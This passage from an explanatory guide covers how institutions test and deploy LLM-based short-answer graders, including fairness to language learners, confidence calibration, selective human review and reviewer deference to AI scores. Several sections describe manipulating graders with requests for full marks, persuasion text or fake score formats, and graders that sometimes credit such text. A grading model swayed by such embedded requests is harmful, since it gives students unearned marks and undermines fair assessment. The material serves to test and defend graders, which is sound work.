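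A test needs more than one example of each kind of misleading answer, and altering real answers gives a stronger test than inventing new ones. Suppose a tester adds a request for full marks to 50 answers worth 1 point. If the grader raises 12 of the scores, but raises only one when it regrades the unaltered answers, the request is affecting the scores. The tester should count raised and lowered scores separately. Even if the grader raised none of the 50, the true rate could still be about 6%.

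The set should also contain harmless answers that resemble the misleading ones. A student who adds "Sorry, I ran out of time" is also addressing the reader, but shouldn't lose points for it. A filter that rejects meaningless text to prevent cheating may also reject correct answers with many spelling errors, which would be unfair to the students who wrote them.

### From random letters to language models

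Researchers were fooling automated short-answer graders before prompted language models came into use. According to *GradingAttack* (2026), Ding and colleagues (2020) submitted random characters, shuffled words and machine-generated text, and found that even simple tricks could greatly reduce accuracy. Filighera and colleagues warned in the same year that students might exploit such weaknesses. In 2024 they deceived graders based on Google's language models BERT and T5 by inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers, although people were unlikely to notice anything odd.

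Williamson cites a comparison of essay-scoring engines in which the newer, BERT-based ones were more likely than an older feature-based one to give undeserved credit for shuffled words, off-topic text and nonsense written in complex language.

Some prompted models also lower their scores for nonsense too little. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which AI systems rated answers to questions about teaching material. The organisers shuffled words, substituted random text or swapped in questions about different material. Most systems gave lower ratings, but the baseline system's average fell only from 65 to 49 out of 100. The answers didn't come from real students, so this is only indirect evidence about grading.

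Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran a closer test on school science answers from SciEntsBank. Their grader was Qwen 2.5-72B, a model now well behind the frontier, and they gave it the question, a reference answer and scoring guidelines. They then replaced students' answers with empty phrases such as "I don't know", attempts to persuade the grader, or text that imitated the format of a score. The model rejected more than 90% of each kind.

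Given only the word "solution", the model sometimes built a correct explanation from the reference answer and credited the student with it. It also occasionally gave partial credit to answers containing praise of their own quality. Even with a failure rate below 10%, a student who would otherwise leave the answer blank has nothing to lose by trying. The experiment replaced whole answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a student adds such text to a partly correct answer, where it could be enough to earn the missing point.

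The same model was less strict with real answers that missed the point, and often classified irrelevant ones as partly correct. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite similar findings from university courses taught in Finnish, where GPT-4 gave too few answers a failing grade. A test with only blatant nonsense will therefore make a lenient grader look safer than it is. Plausible wrong answers, such as the fluent one about "extra oxygen", are a harder test.

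A faulty answer key can mislead a grader too, as Yeadon and colleagues' false physics solutions did.

### Correct answers in faulty English

Surface changes to an answer can also lower a student's score. Deng and colleagues altered the science answers automatically and compared the model's verdicts with the original human labels. Paraphrases and added hyphens made little difference. Typing errors, errors like those in scanned text, and filler words all reduced accuracy, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most.

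Some of that loss came from faulty word substitutions rather than from the model. In examples the researchers examined, the supposed synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the original label may no longer have been right. If software changed "less oxygen reaches the muscles" to "less air reaches the muscles", a marker might reasonably withhold the point. People should therefore rescore altered answers before using them to judge a grader.

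The effect of style seems to depend on the task. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to responses from a set of 180 in mathematics, programming and essay writing. In essays, all three changes significantly affected both tested models' scores, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. Telling the models to ignore style did not remove the effect. Scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

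Short science answers fall somewhere between these tasks. The rubric requires particular facts, as in mathematics, but the grader has to find them in a student's prose. Jadhav's results are a good reason to test an instruction such as "ignore spelling" before relying on it.

### Comparing groups of students

An institution can look for unequal treatment by subtracting the human marker's score from the automated grader's for every answer, then averaging the differences within each group, such as language learners, dialect speakers or students with dyslexia. Dividing each average by the standard deviation of the scores gives the group's standardized mean difference (SMD).

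Suppose 1,000 students answer the carbon monoxide question. For 900 of them, the grader scores 0.05 standard deviations above the markers. For the other 100, who are language learners, it scores 0.25 below. The overall difference is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.02

The overall figure is well within the 2012 limit of 0.15, but the learners' figure is outside it, and the two groups differ by 0.30. If the standard deviation is 0.80 points, as in the earlier table of 100 answers, the learners lose 20 points in total and the other students gain 36. That could mean that one learner in five receives a point too few.

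An SMD near zero doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that developers usually report only the SMD for each group. Casabianca and colleagues suggest comparing QWK across groups too. It helps to compare each group's QWK with the QWK between two human markers for that group, since people may also find its answers harder to score.

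The number of answers from the smallest group limits what the test can find. In the earlier table, the differences between grader and reference scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, or 0.625 of the standard deviation of the scores. The 95% margin of error for a group of *n* students is then

1.96 × 0.625 / √*n*

The margin is 0.12 for 100 learners and 0.27 for 20, so a difference of −0.25 is very unlikely to be chance in the larger group but could be chance in the smaller one. Narrowing the margin to 0.10 takes about 150 answers from the group, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes 600, so the institution usually has to collect extra answers from smaller groups.

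*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) presents a statistical method for small groups, which its abstract describes as robust to small samples. Whatever the method, the institution should choose the groups in advance. Testing 20 groups on ten questions at the usual 5% significance level would produce about ten false alarms even if the grader treated everyone alike.

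### Language learners in California and Germany

Two recent studies found that short-answer graders treated language groups differently, but in opposite directions. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each worth 0 to 2 points. Each question had about 200,000 answers, including about 30,000 from English language learners. To imitate a smaller testing programme, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 1,400 answers per question.

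The resulting graders agreed with the human scores on 89% to 94% of answers. But on all five questions, they widened the gap between the shares of learners and other students who received full marks. The increase was between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores, and was statistically significant on every question across ten training runs.

Two kinds of error can widen this gap. Let *U* be the share of a group that wrongly receives full marks and *L* the share that wrongly loses them. Then

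increase in the gap = (*U* for others − *U* for learners) + (*L* for learners − *L* for others)

Suppose markers give full marks to 30% of other students and 10% of learners. The automated grader wrongly gives full marks to 4% of other students and 1% of learners, and wrongly withholds them from 3% of each group. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 23, entirely because other students receive more undeserved full marks. But the withheld marks do more harm to learners, because three in ten of the learners who earned full marks lose them, compared with one in ten of the other students who earned them.

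Wang and colleagues blame the small number of top-scoring learners, who supplied less than 1% of all answers. Training reduces the average error over all answers, so the rest of the data largely determine which answers the model gives full marks. If most good answers use fluent phrases, the model may learn to associate fluency with high marks.

The graders widened the difference between the groups' mean scores by only 0.003 to 0.028 points, compared with 0.24 points in the invented example. The study also shows that smaller programmes may miss the problem because they have too few learner answers that earned full marks. Among questions with about 200 learner answers, roughly 60% had ten or fewer with full marks. A test set made from a fifth of the data would typically contain three or fewer of these.

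*Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) examined reading comprehension answers from Germany's part of the 2015 PISA survey, an international test of 15-year-olds. The most accurate grader showed no discernible gender differences, but it gave students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home slightly higher scores than their answers deserved. The grader recognised wrong answers less reliably than right ones, which favours groups that give more wrong answers.

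This can happen even if the grader treats every answer alike. Suppose it accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, whoever wrote them. In a group where 80% of answers are right, it accepts

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 79%

In a group where 40% of answers are right, the grader accepts 47%, so this group gains seven percentage points while the first group loses one. The institution should therefore also compare students whose answers deserve the same score. Otherwise, accepting a group's wrong answers could hide how often the grader rejects its right ones.

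Williamson describes a method that makes both comparisons, using an estimate of the true score for the second.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues extend fairness to students who partly understand a topic, because graders make most of their errors on partly correct answers. A language group with many such answers would receive less accurate scores overall, even if the grader were equally accurate for everyone at each score level.

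Removing names and group labels doesn't prevent unequal treatment. In the California data, software could usually distinguish learners' answers from other students' answers, even when the human scores were the same. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 essays and found that the model could partly infer writers' first-language backgrounds. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Strongly non-native phrasing could cause both the correct identification and the larger errors, so this result doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

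### When markers share the bias

If markers take a point off answers in broken English and the grader does the same, their scores will match for every group. A grader trained on those markers' scores will tend to learn the same habit. A prompted model doesn't learn from the institution's markers, but Williamson notes that it may carry biases from its training data, which customers can't inspect.

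The institution can test its markers with edited answers. An editor corrects the spelling and grammar of 200 learners' answers without changing the science or making vague answers clearer, because a clearer answer might deserve a higher score. Each marker receives a random mixture of originals and corrected versions, but never both versions of one answer. If corrected versions score 0.15 points higher on average, the markers are probably penalising language errors that they should ignore under the rubric. Running the same pairs through the automated grader shows whether it also penalises these errors.

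Results from the rest of the exam can help locate the bias. An analysis of differential item functioning compares students from different groups who have similar overall results, to see whether one group does unusually badly on a particular question. Casabianca and colleagues propose running it first with the human scores and then with the grader's. If learners do unusually badly only under the grader's scores, the grader is the likely cause. If they do so under both, the question's wording or the markers may be at fault. This method can miss a bias that affects the whole exam, because the overall results would also contain it.

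Weak agreement between human raters also makes it hard to tell whether the model or the raters treated groups differently. Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender or language across a full set of French certification essays. Among the essays on which raters agreed weakly, however, the language that test-takers used accounted for 20% of the variation in one model's scoring errors. They found no bias on a separate collection used to check whether the results generalised.

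Even two independent markers can leave errors in the reference scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the 96 appeals against Estonian essay scores in 2024 led to a higher score. Students who appeal are not a random sample, so this percentage doesn't show how common errors are. It also doesn't show whether markers are harder on particular groups.

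### What a failed test should lead to

The institution should set limits before testing, as with accuracy. For scores that count toward a grade, it might require that no request addressed to the grader raises a score and that no group's SMD is below −0.10. If a group is too small to test against that limit, the result is inconclusive, and the institution needs more answers from that group before it can call the grader fair.

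If a grader fails a group test, the institution should first have new markers rescore the answers on which the grader and the original markers differed, along with some on which they agreed. The new markers should not see the earlier scores or the students' groups. If the new markers agree with the grader, the reference scores need correcting. If they agree with the original markers, the institution should find out which questions, criteria and score levels produce the errors.

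Some faults are simple to fix. Ordinary code can give blank answers zero, and a clearer rubric can specify how many marks to deduct for a contradiction. Examples of correct answers in everyday or faulty English may help a prompted model, although the institution must test whether they do.

A trained grader may need more training answers from the affected group. Wang and colleagues added 20 artificial full-mark answers for each California question, using GPT-4o to rewrite other students' good answers in language typical of learners. This reduced the extra gap in full marks on four of the five questions, with almost no change in accuracy. On the fifth, the gap grew from 1.56 to 1.70 percentage points, and adding 20 real answers had the same effect. Artificial answers could also train the grader on a language model's imitation of how learners write, so the test set should contain only real answers.

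A correction has to change how the grader scores answers. Adding 0.25 standard deviations to every learner's score would make the averages match, but learners whose scores were already right would be scored too high, and two students who wrote the same answer would receive different scores.

After any repair, the institution needs to test the grader on new answers. It should also repeat the ordinary accuracy test, because a stricter rule against misleading answers may reject honest ones. If the grader still scores learners too low on one question, people should mark that question for everyone. If they marked only the answers of known learners, they would miss learners the school has not identified, and other students would keep the excess points the grader gave them.

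## Choosing which scores a person must check

People usually can't check every score an automated grader gives, so an institution needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 answers to the carbon monoxide question and gets 120 wrong. A rule flags 200 answers for review, and these contain 72 of the errors. If the reviewers correct all of them, 48 errors remain among the 800 unchecked scores, which is 6%. A random 200 answers would contain only about 24 errors, so about 12% of the unchecked scores would be wrong.

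Selective checking leaves most answers without a human reader, which the law doesn't always allow. In England it would probably make AI the sole marker of those 800 answers, and German examiners have to read every script. In such cases, a person must mark every answer first, and a rule can only be used to select which ones get a second look.

### Four rules

| Answers to check | Errors found | Errors missed |
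|---|---|---|
| A random share | Every kind, in proportion to how common it is | Most of them, unless the share is large |
| Low confidence | Errors on answers where the grader signals doubt | Errors the grader makes with confidence |
| Disagreement between runs or models | Unstable scores, and mistakes that only some of the models make | Mistakes common to every run and model |
| Closeness to a grade boundary | Small errors that could change a grade | Errors large enough to move a student far from the boundary |

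Random checks find few errors for the effort, but they can catch any kind of error, and reviewers can use them to estimate how many errors the other rules miss. Suppose 30 of the 48 remaining errors are correct answers in everyday language, which the grader marks wrong with high confidence on every run. A random sample of 100 of the 800 unchecked answers would include about four of these on average, and would have a 98% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who spots the pattern can correct the rubric and have every answer graded again, which also helps students whose answers were not in the sample.

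Comparing several prompts or models gives a better chance of finding mistakes that one prompt causes every time, which rerunning that prompt can't expose. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, describes severe under-grading of students who had attempted the work in good faith, which tests with a single prompt did not reveal.

An institution can also compare the AI grader's scores with a person's. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes having a person mark first, then sending any question with a large gap between the human and AI scores to another marker. Estonia already does this with two human markers on its school-leaving essays. According to Karjus and colleagues, the two score each essay blind, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. That happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in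 2024.

A boundary rule selects papers for checking based on the student's total. Suppose an exam has 20 short answers, and each score has a 12% chance of being wrong by one point, as often too high as too low. The standard deviation of the error in the total is √(20 × 0.12), or about 1.5 points. More than 95% of totals will then be within three points of the correct one, so people should check papers up to three points on either side of the pass mark. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the grader rejects one student's everyday language on eight questions, that student's total could be too far below the pass mark for anyone to check it.

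For high-stakes exams, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full-credit scores and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This rule assigns people the answers that automated graders handle worst, but it depends on the full marks being right. In the earlier table of 100 answers, 10 of the grader's 36 full marks were too high, and under this rule nobody would have checked them.

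### Confidence and calibration

A grader's confidence is a number that should express how likely a score is to be right. In a well-calibrated grader, for example, 90% of the scores given with 90% confidence are right. The table groups the 1,000 answers by confidence level. The last two columns show what happens if people check every answer at or below that row's level.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Right | Answers checked | Error rate among the rest |
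|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 | 36 | 55% | 80 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 120 | 36 | 70% | 200 | 6.0% |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 90% | 500 | 3.6% |
| 98% | 500 | 18 | 96% | 1,000 | None left |

This grader is well calibrated at 90% but overconfident at 70% and 80%. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the answers:

0.08 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.016 = 0.032

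Confidence helps a person choose which scores to check only if right scores tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A grader that reported 88% confidence in every score would be perfectly calibrated here, since 88% of the scores are right, but nobody could use that number to decide which to check. A statistic called the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at separating right scores from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For the grader in the table it is 0.78.

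To set a cutoff, the institution needs answers with reference scores that the developers did not use to build the grader. It decides what error rate it can accept among unchecked scores, sorts the answers by confidence, and finds the lowest cutoff that meets the limit. With a limit of 6%, people would check every answer below 90% confidence. The institution should then test the cutoff on a second set of answers, because it may have met the limit on the first set partly by chance. The second set has to be large. An observed error rate of 6% has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points with 800 unchecked answers, but 3.7 points with 160.

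### How well language models signal doubt

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three measures of confidence for seven open-weight models that judged whether answers met a criterion. The measures were the confidence the model stated from 1 to 10, the probability it gave to the word "yes" or "no", and the share of five runs that agreed with the majority verdict. The table below gives averages for the four larger models on two collections of short science answers. Its last column is the share of verdicts that could go unchecked while keeping errors among them to at most 10%.

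| Collection | Measure | Verdicts right | Calibration error | AUC | Share unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | Stated confidence | 78.3% | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Word probability | 78.1% | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| SciEntsBank | Five votes | 78.3% | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| Beetle | Stated confidence | 73.5% | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| Beetle | Word probability | 73.2% | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |
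| Beetle | Five votes | 72.7% | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence, which was the best calibrated and needs only one run. However, it still predicted poorly which verdicts were wrong, with an AUC well below the 0.78 in the invented example. With a stricter limit of 5% errors, the best result in the study let only 19.5% of verdicts go unchecked. The models in the study are now well behind the best available. A more accurate grader would make fewer errors, but they would not necessarily be easier to spot.

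Voting did badly because each model's votes rarely differed. All five votes matched in 89.5% of cases, although about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, most of the errors would have come from unanimous votes.

Stated confidence also clusters near the top of the scale. Fewer than 1% of the best-calibrated model's confidence values were below 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have flagged almost no scores.

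### The SURE study

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested a disagreement rule called SURE on a whole introductory programming course for psychologists in Amsterdam. They used 46 graduate students' answers to 130 questions from five assignments. The questions included both coding exercises and open questions, so the results apply only partly to short answers.

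Three small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, scored each answer 20 times on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each model's final score was its most common one, and its certainty was the share of runs that gave that score. If the certainty was below 0.7 (fewer than 14 of the 20 runs), a human score replaced the model's. The researchers also pooled the three models' scores into an ensemble and applied the same rule.

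They chose the cutoff using the first assignment. For each of 56 setups, they found the cutoff with the highest F1, a measure that balances the errors a rule finds against those it misses and the checks it wastes:

F1 = 2 × errors flagged / (2 × errors flagged + right scores flagged + errors missed)

For the rule that flags 200 of 1,000 answers, F1 is 144 / (144 + 128 + 48), or 0.45. The researchers then applied 0.7, the median of the 56 cutoffs, to the other four assignments. F1 weights wasted checks and missed errors equally. But a missed error may lower a student's grade, while a wasted check takes only a few seconds, so a high-stakes exam needs a cutoff that flags more answers.

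Four of the researchers had marked the answers independently, although one marked only two of the assignments. The reference score was the most common score they gave. The table shows how often the ensemble's assignment grades fell within the range of the human markers' grades, and the largest distance from that range on a 10-point scale.

| Assignment | Grades in range: vote only | Grades in range: SURE | Largest miss: vote only | Largest miss: SURE | Marking time saved |
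|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26–29% |
| 5 | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45–46% |

On individual answers, the ensemble with human regrading matched the reference score an estimated 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the human markers. The single models with regrading matched it 78% to 89% of the time.

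The study reports the marking time spent on regrading, not the share of answers regraded. The headline saving of 40% to 90% is higher than a careful user should expect. The ensemble, the only one of these setups to match human accuracy on all four later assignments, saved 26% to 58% of marking time. On the same assignments, gpt-oss-20b saved 78% to 87%, but only 52% to 80% of its grades fell in the human range. It saved more time partly because it left more of its wrong scores unflagged.

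The regrading was also a simulation. For each flagged answer, Korthals and colleagues substituted a score that one of the four markers had already given. The same markers' scores determined the target range, so replacing more of the models' scores would bring grades into that range almost automatically. The markers had never seen the models' scores, so the study doesn't show how well people correct a score they can already see.

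In another test, GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, scored each answer to the four later assignments seven times. With the same cutoff, this saved about 93% of marking time, and 87% of course grades fell in the human range. Combining GPT-5 with two weaker models raised the share of grades in that range to 96% but cut the time saved to about 40%. GPT-5 repeated its scores so consistently, right or wrong, that the rule flagged few of its answers. Disagreement with the weaker models exposed some of its repeated errors.

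Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might make human review unnecessary. One course is limited evidence for this, and six of its 46 students still had a grade outside the human range after GPT-5's flagged scores were replaced. Those grades fell outside the range by at most half a grade point, but that could affect whether a student near the pass mark passes.

A better rubric can remove some of the consistent errors that flagging misses. In the researchers' earlier work, GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0", because the rubric required them to mention division by zero explicitly. That rubric led to wrong scores for 45% of the answers. After the researchers reworded it, 14% of the scores were wrong, although different models did the grading.

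When scores count toward course credit, an institution could have people mark the answers on which different models disagree, all papers near a grade boundary, and a random sample of the rest. Korthals and colleagues warn that a student's language or writing style may affect how likely an answer is to be flagged, so the institution should also compare how often the rule misses errors in different groups of students.

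### How a proposed score sways the reviewer

A reviewer who sees a score before reading the answer may simply accept it. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 exam scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the examiners' marks agreed with the original ones.

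*Examiners annotations practice and purpose* cites a possible explanation from the psychologist Donald Laming: other information, including earlier annotations, sways examiners when the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. If so, selective review makes the problem worse, because it sends people the answers whose scores are most in doubt.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how an AI label affected 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five-part exercise, a list stating which parts were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where one part was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from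 an AI system.

In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points from it when the proposal was labelled as AI-generated. The study's regression estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, though the plain averages differ by only about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference.

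Real reviewers would probably do worse in one respect, because nobody tells them which parts are correct. But the teachers were answering a survey that affected no student's grade, so they may have taken less care than real reviewers would. The experiment also had no group without a proposed mark, so it measures the effect of the AI label and not the full effect of seeing a score. The result is still worrying for automated graders that tend to be harsh, as those in the SURE study were. The teachers who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, and a school might well choose such people to oversee its grader.

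In blind second marking, the marker sees only the answer and the rubric, so the proposed score can't sway them. Reviewing a proposed score may be quicker, especially if the grader quotes a passage for each criterion, but it is less independent. In the example of 1,000 answers, if reviewers who see the proposed scores miss 18 of the 72 flagged errors, 66 scores will be wrong instead of 48. Blind markers who are right 93% of the time will still get about 14 of the 200 flagged answers wrong. Sending answers to a third marker whenever the blind mark and the grader's score differ would catch many of these mistakes.

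*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) tested a compromise in which ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones scored 50 essays on their own, then saw the AI's scores, confidence and explanations and could revise their marks. If the marking software stores the original and revised marks, the institution can see how often people change their marks and whether the changes are improvements.

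An institution that prefers to show its staff the proposed scores can measure how much those scores influence them. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a Cambridge Assessment study, gave senior examiners one pack of 100 scripts with the original marks and comments and another pack without them. The same design would work with an automated grader's scores, including some that are deliberately wrong. Warning staff about AI errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings reduced the influence of AI errors on people's decisions, but their experiments used medical tasks.

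### When checking cancels the saving

Suppose a person takes *m* seconds to mark an answer and *r* seconds to check a flagged one. If *f* is the share of answers flagged and *S* is the time spent preparing the grader, the time saved on *N* answers is

*N* × (*m* − *f* × *r*) − *S*

In the SURE study, the three people who marked all four later assignments took an average of about 12 to 15 seconds per answer on them, counting blank answers as taking no time. Suppose marking an answer takes 12 seconds on average, but a flagged answer takes 18 because it is harder. If 20% of answers are flagged, automated grading saves 8.4 seconds per answer. If two-thirds are flagged, it saves no time, even before counting preparation.

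Preparation can easily take seven hours. Two markers need a combined 2 hours and 40 minutes to each score 400 held-out answers at 12 seconds per answer, and someone has to write and test the rubric. At 8.4 seconds saved per answer, the institution recovers that time after 3,000 answers. A lecturer with 100 students and ten questions would need three exams to reach that number, and would have to use the same questions each time, because new questions need new rubrics and tests. An exam board with 50,000 answers to one question would recover the time after 6% of them.

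Smaller classes need a way to prepare that takes less work. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues have a teacher mark about 15 answers to each question, chosen to range from very similar to the model answer to very different from it. A simple formula then scores the rest from their similarity to the model answer. On computer-science answers scored from 0 to 5, the root mean squared error was 0.72 points, and it fell to about 0.60 when the teacher marked 23. Marking 15 answers is half the work in a class of 30 but 5% in a class of 300. Desmarais and colleagues have not yet shown whether their method can identify which of the remaining scores need checking, and a teacher who has to check them all may finish sooner by marking the answers from scratch.

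## Running a trial, releasing scores and handling appeals

Tests on stored answers miss some problems that occur in real use. Students type answers into the wrong box, markers fall behind, and the grader sometimes returns no score. A trial on live answers reveals these problems, and it harms nobody as long as students don't receive the grader's scores.

### From a silent trial to scores that count

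In a silent trial, markers score every answer as usual and students receive only the markers' scores. The automated grader scores the same answers, but the markers can't see its results, and nobody changes the prompt until the trial is over. Texas ran a simpler trial, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a fact sheet from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education service centres. The state ran its scoring engine on answers from spring 2023 that only people had scored. The engine matched people's scores about as often as people matched each other's, or more often. The Florida Department of Education also trialled automated essay scoring before making it the main scorer.

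The institution then compares the results with limits it wrote down before the trial. It also has to specify which answers the limits apply to. The Texas Education Agency required its engine's exact agreement with the final human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people. On a two-point question for tenth-graders, the gap was 7.1 percentage points on answers kept out of the engine's training and 4.6 on a larger random sample that included training answers, so the question met the limit only on the larger sample. Even in that sample, the gap exceeded the limit among boys and among students still learning English.

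If the results are within the limits, the institution can release scores for practice work, where a wrong score does little damage. Students then know that software is scoring them, so the institution can check whether this changes how they write, which it can't do in a silent trial. Teachers should read every answer whose score a student questions, along with a random sample of the rest.

The next step is to use the grader for scores that count, one type of question at a time, with people checking the answers that the flagging rule selects. The law may restrict this use, as it does for public qualifications in England. If a result crosses a limit at any stage, markers take over the grading and the institution withholds any unreleased scores. It therefore needs to keep enough trained markers to take over.

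### An acceptance record for the carbon monoxide question

An acceptance record puts the limits, the evidence and the decision on one page, so that someone who wasn't involved can see why the institution trusted the grader. The record below is for a grader proposed for practice and for course credit in a college biology course. The figures are invented and describe a better grader than the one in the earlier table of 100 answers.

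Two markers scored 600 live answers in a silent trial, and an expert settled their differences to produce the reference scores. These were 0 points for 180 answers, 1 for 240 and 2 for 180. The grader's score differed from the reference score on 60 answers. The grader meets a limit only if the whole 95% interval is inside it, not just the observed figure.

| Criterion | Limit set before the trial | Evidence | Result |
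|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | Agreement with the first marker at most 5 points below the second marker's | 89% against 91%, a difference of 2 points (up to 4.8) | Met |
| Accuracy, partly correct answers | At most 10% receive full marks | 14 of 240, or 5.8% (up to 8.8%) | Met |
| Severity | SMD between −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | Met |
| Reproducibility | At most 2% of answers change score over three runs | 5 of 600, or 0.8% (up to 1.6%) | Met |
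| Correct reasons | An instructor accepts at least 90% | 188 of 200, or 94% (at least 90.7%) | Met |
| Faithful reasons | The grader withdraws at least 80% of points when the quoted passage is gone, and at most 15% when another passage is | 88 of 100 (at least 81.6%) and 6 of 100 (up to 10.7%) | Met |
| Misleading answers | At most 5% of requests for marks raise a score | 0 of 100 (up to about 3%) | Met |
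| Language learners | SMD no lower than −0.10 | −0.06 for 40 students (−0.19 to 0.07) | Inconclusive |
| Unchecked scores | At most 8% wrong | 22 of 492, or 4.5% (up to 6.3%) | Met |

> The grader is approved for practice, but not for course credit until there is enough evidence about language learners. Its use must stop if it gets 17 or more of 100 hidden test answers wrong, or if anyone changes the model, prompt or rubric without a new test. The attachments are the model version, the prompt, the rubric, a table of reference scores against grader scores, and the name of the person responsible.

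Forty answers from language learners are too few to show whether the grader treats them unfairly. If the difference stayed at −0.06, the college would need about 400 of their answers to show that the difference is within the limit. If it shrank to zero, fewer than 70 would be enough. A small college might have to combine several terms' answers, and could not use the grader for credit in the meantime.

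### A midterm with an imperfect grader

An early classroom grader went from homework to an exam in a similar way. In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, Azad, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the grader, which they used in autumn 2019 in an introductory programming course with about 600 students at the University of Illinois. Students read a piece of code and gave a short explanation in plain English of what it did.

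The grader was a simple formula based on which pairs of words appeared next to each other. The researchers first trained it on 100 to 200 answers per question, which staff and older students had made up. They then used it on homework, which students could retry as often as they liked without penalty. Retraining on those homework answers raised the grader's accuracy on the later exam from 83.4% to 88.8%. Real answers were also better training material than the made-up ones.

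The exam was one of three midterms, each worth 10% of the course grade, and the grader scored one of its 24 questions. Students learned at once whether they had earned credit, and then saw correct solutions to compare with their own answers. Azad and colleagues expected complaints, so to limit the harm they gave students three attempts at full credit and let anyone who still had no credit appeal to a person.

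Two researchers later scored all 1,140 exam responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and consulted a third to settle disagreements. The grader had accepted 12% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 between the grader and the final scores, and 0.83 between the two researchers.

Extra attempts reduced one kind of error and increased the other:

| After | Credited, among students who had given a right answer | Credited, among students who had not |
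|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 93.2% | 14.9% |
| Three attempts | 97.7% | 32.9% |

Every student whose right answer the grader rejected on the first attempt earned credit later, though a few did so with a wrong answer. But a third of the students who never gave a right answer also received full credit. This is roughly the 38% expected by chance if a wrong answer has a 14.9% chance of acceptance on each of three independent tries. Students who had been right tended to reword their answers, while the others more often changed the meaning and guessed again.

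Appeals missed three of the seven remaining mistakes. Of the 203 students without credit, 69 appealed, and four of them (5.8%) had been right. Three of the 134 who did not appeal (2.2%) had also been right. Azad and colleagues found these three only through their own check, and then corrected the grade of every student who had wrongly lost credit. They conclude that students can't reliably tell when the grader is wrong, and that relying on appeals rewards the "noisier" ones. But seven wrongly rejected students are too few to show whether appeals were any better than chance at finding mistakes.

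They report no obvious discontent, but students who received undeserved credit had no reason to complain, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If they used repeated attempts again, they would probably allow only two and deduct 10% to 30% from any credit earned on the second.

### How Texas trains and checks its scoring engine

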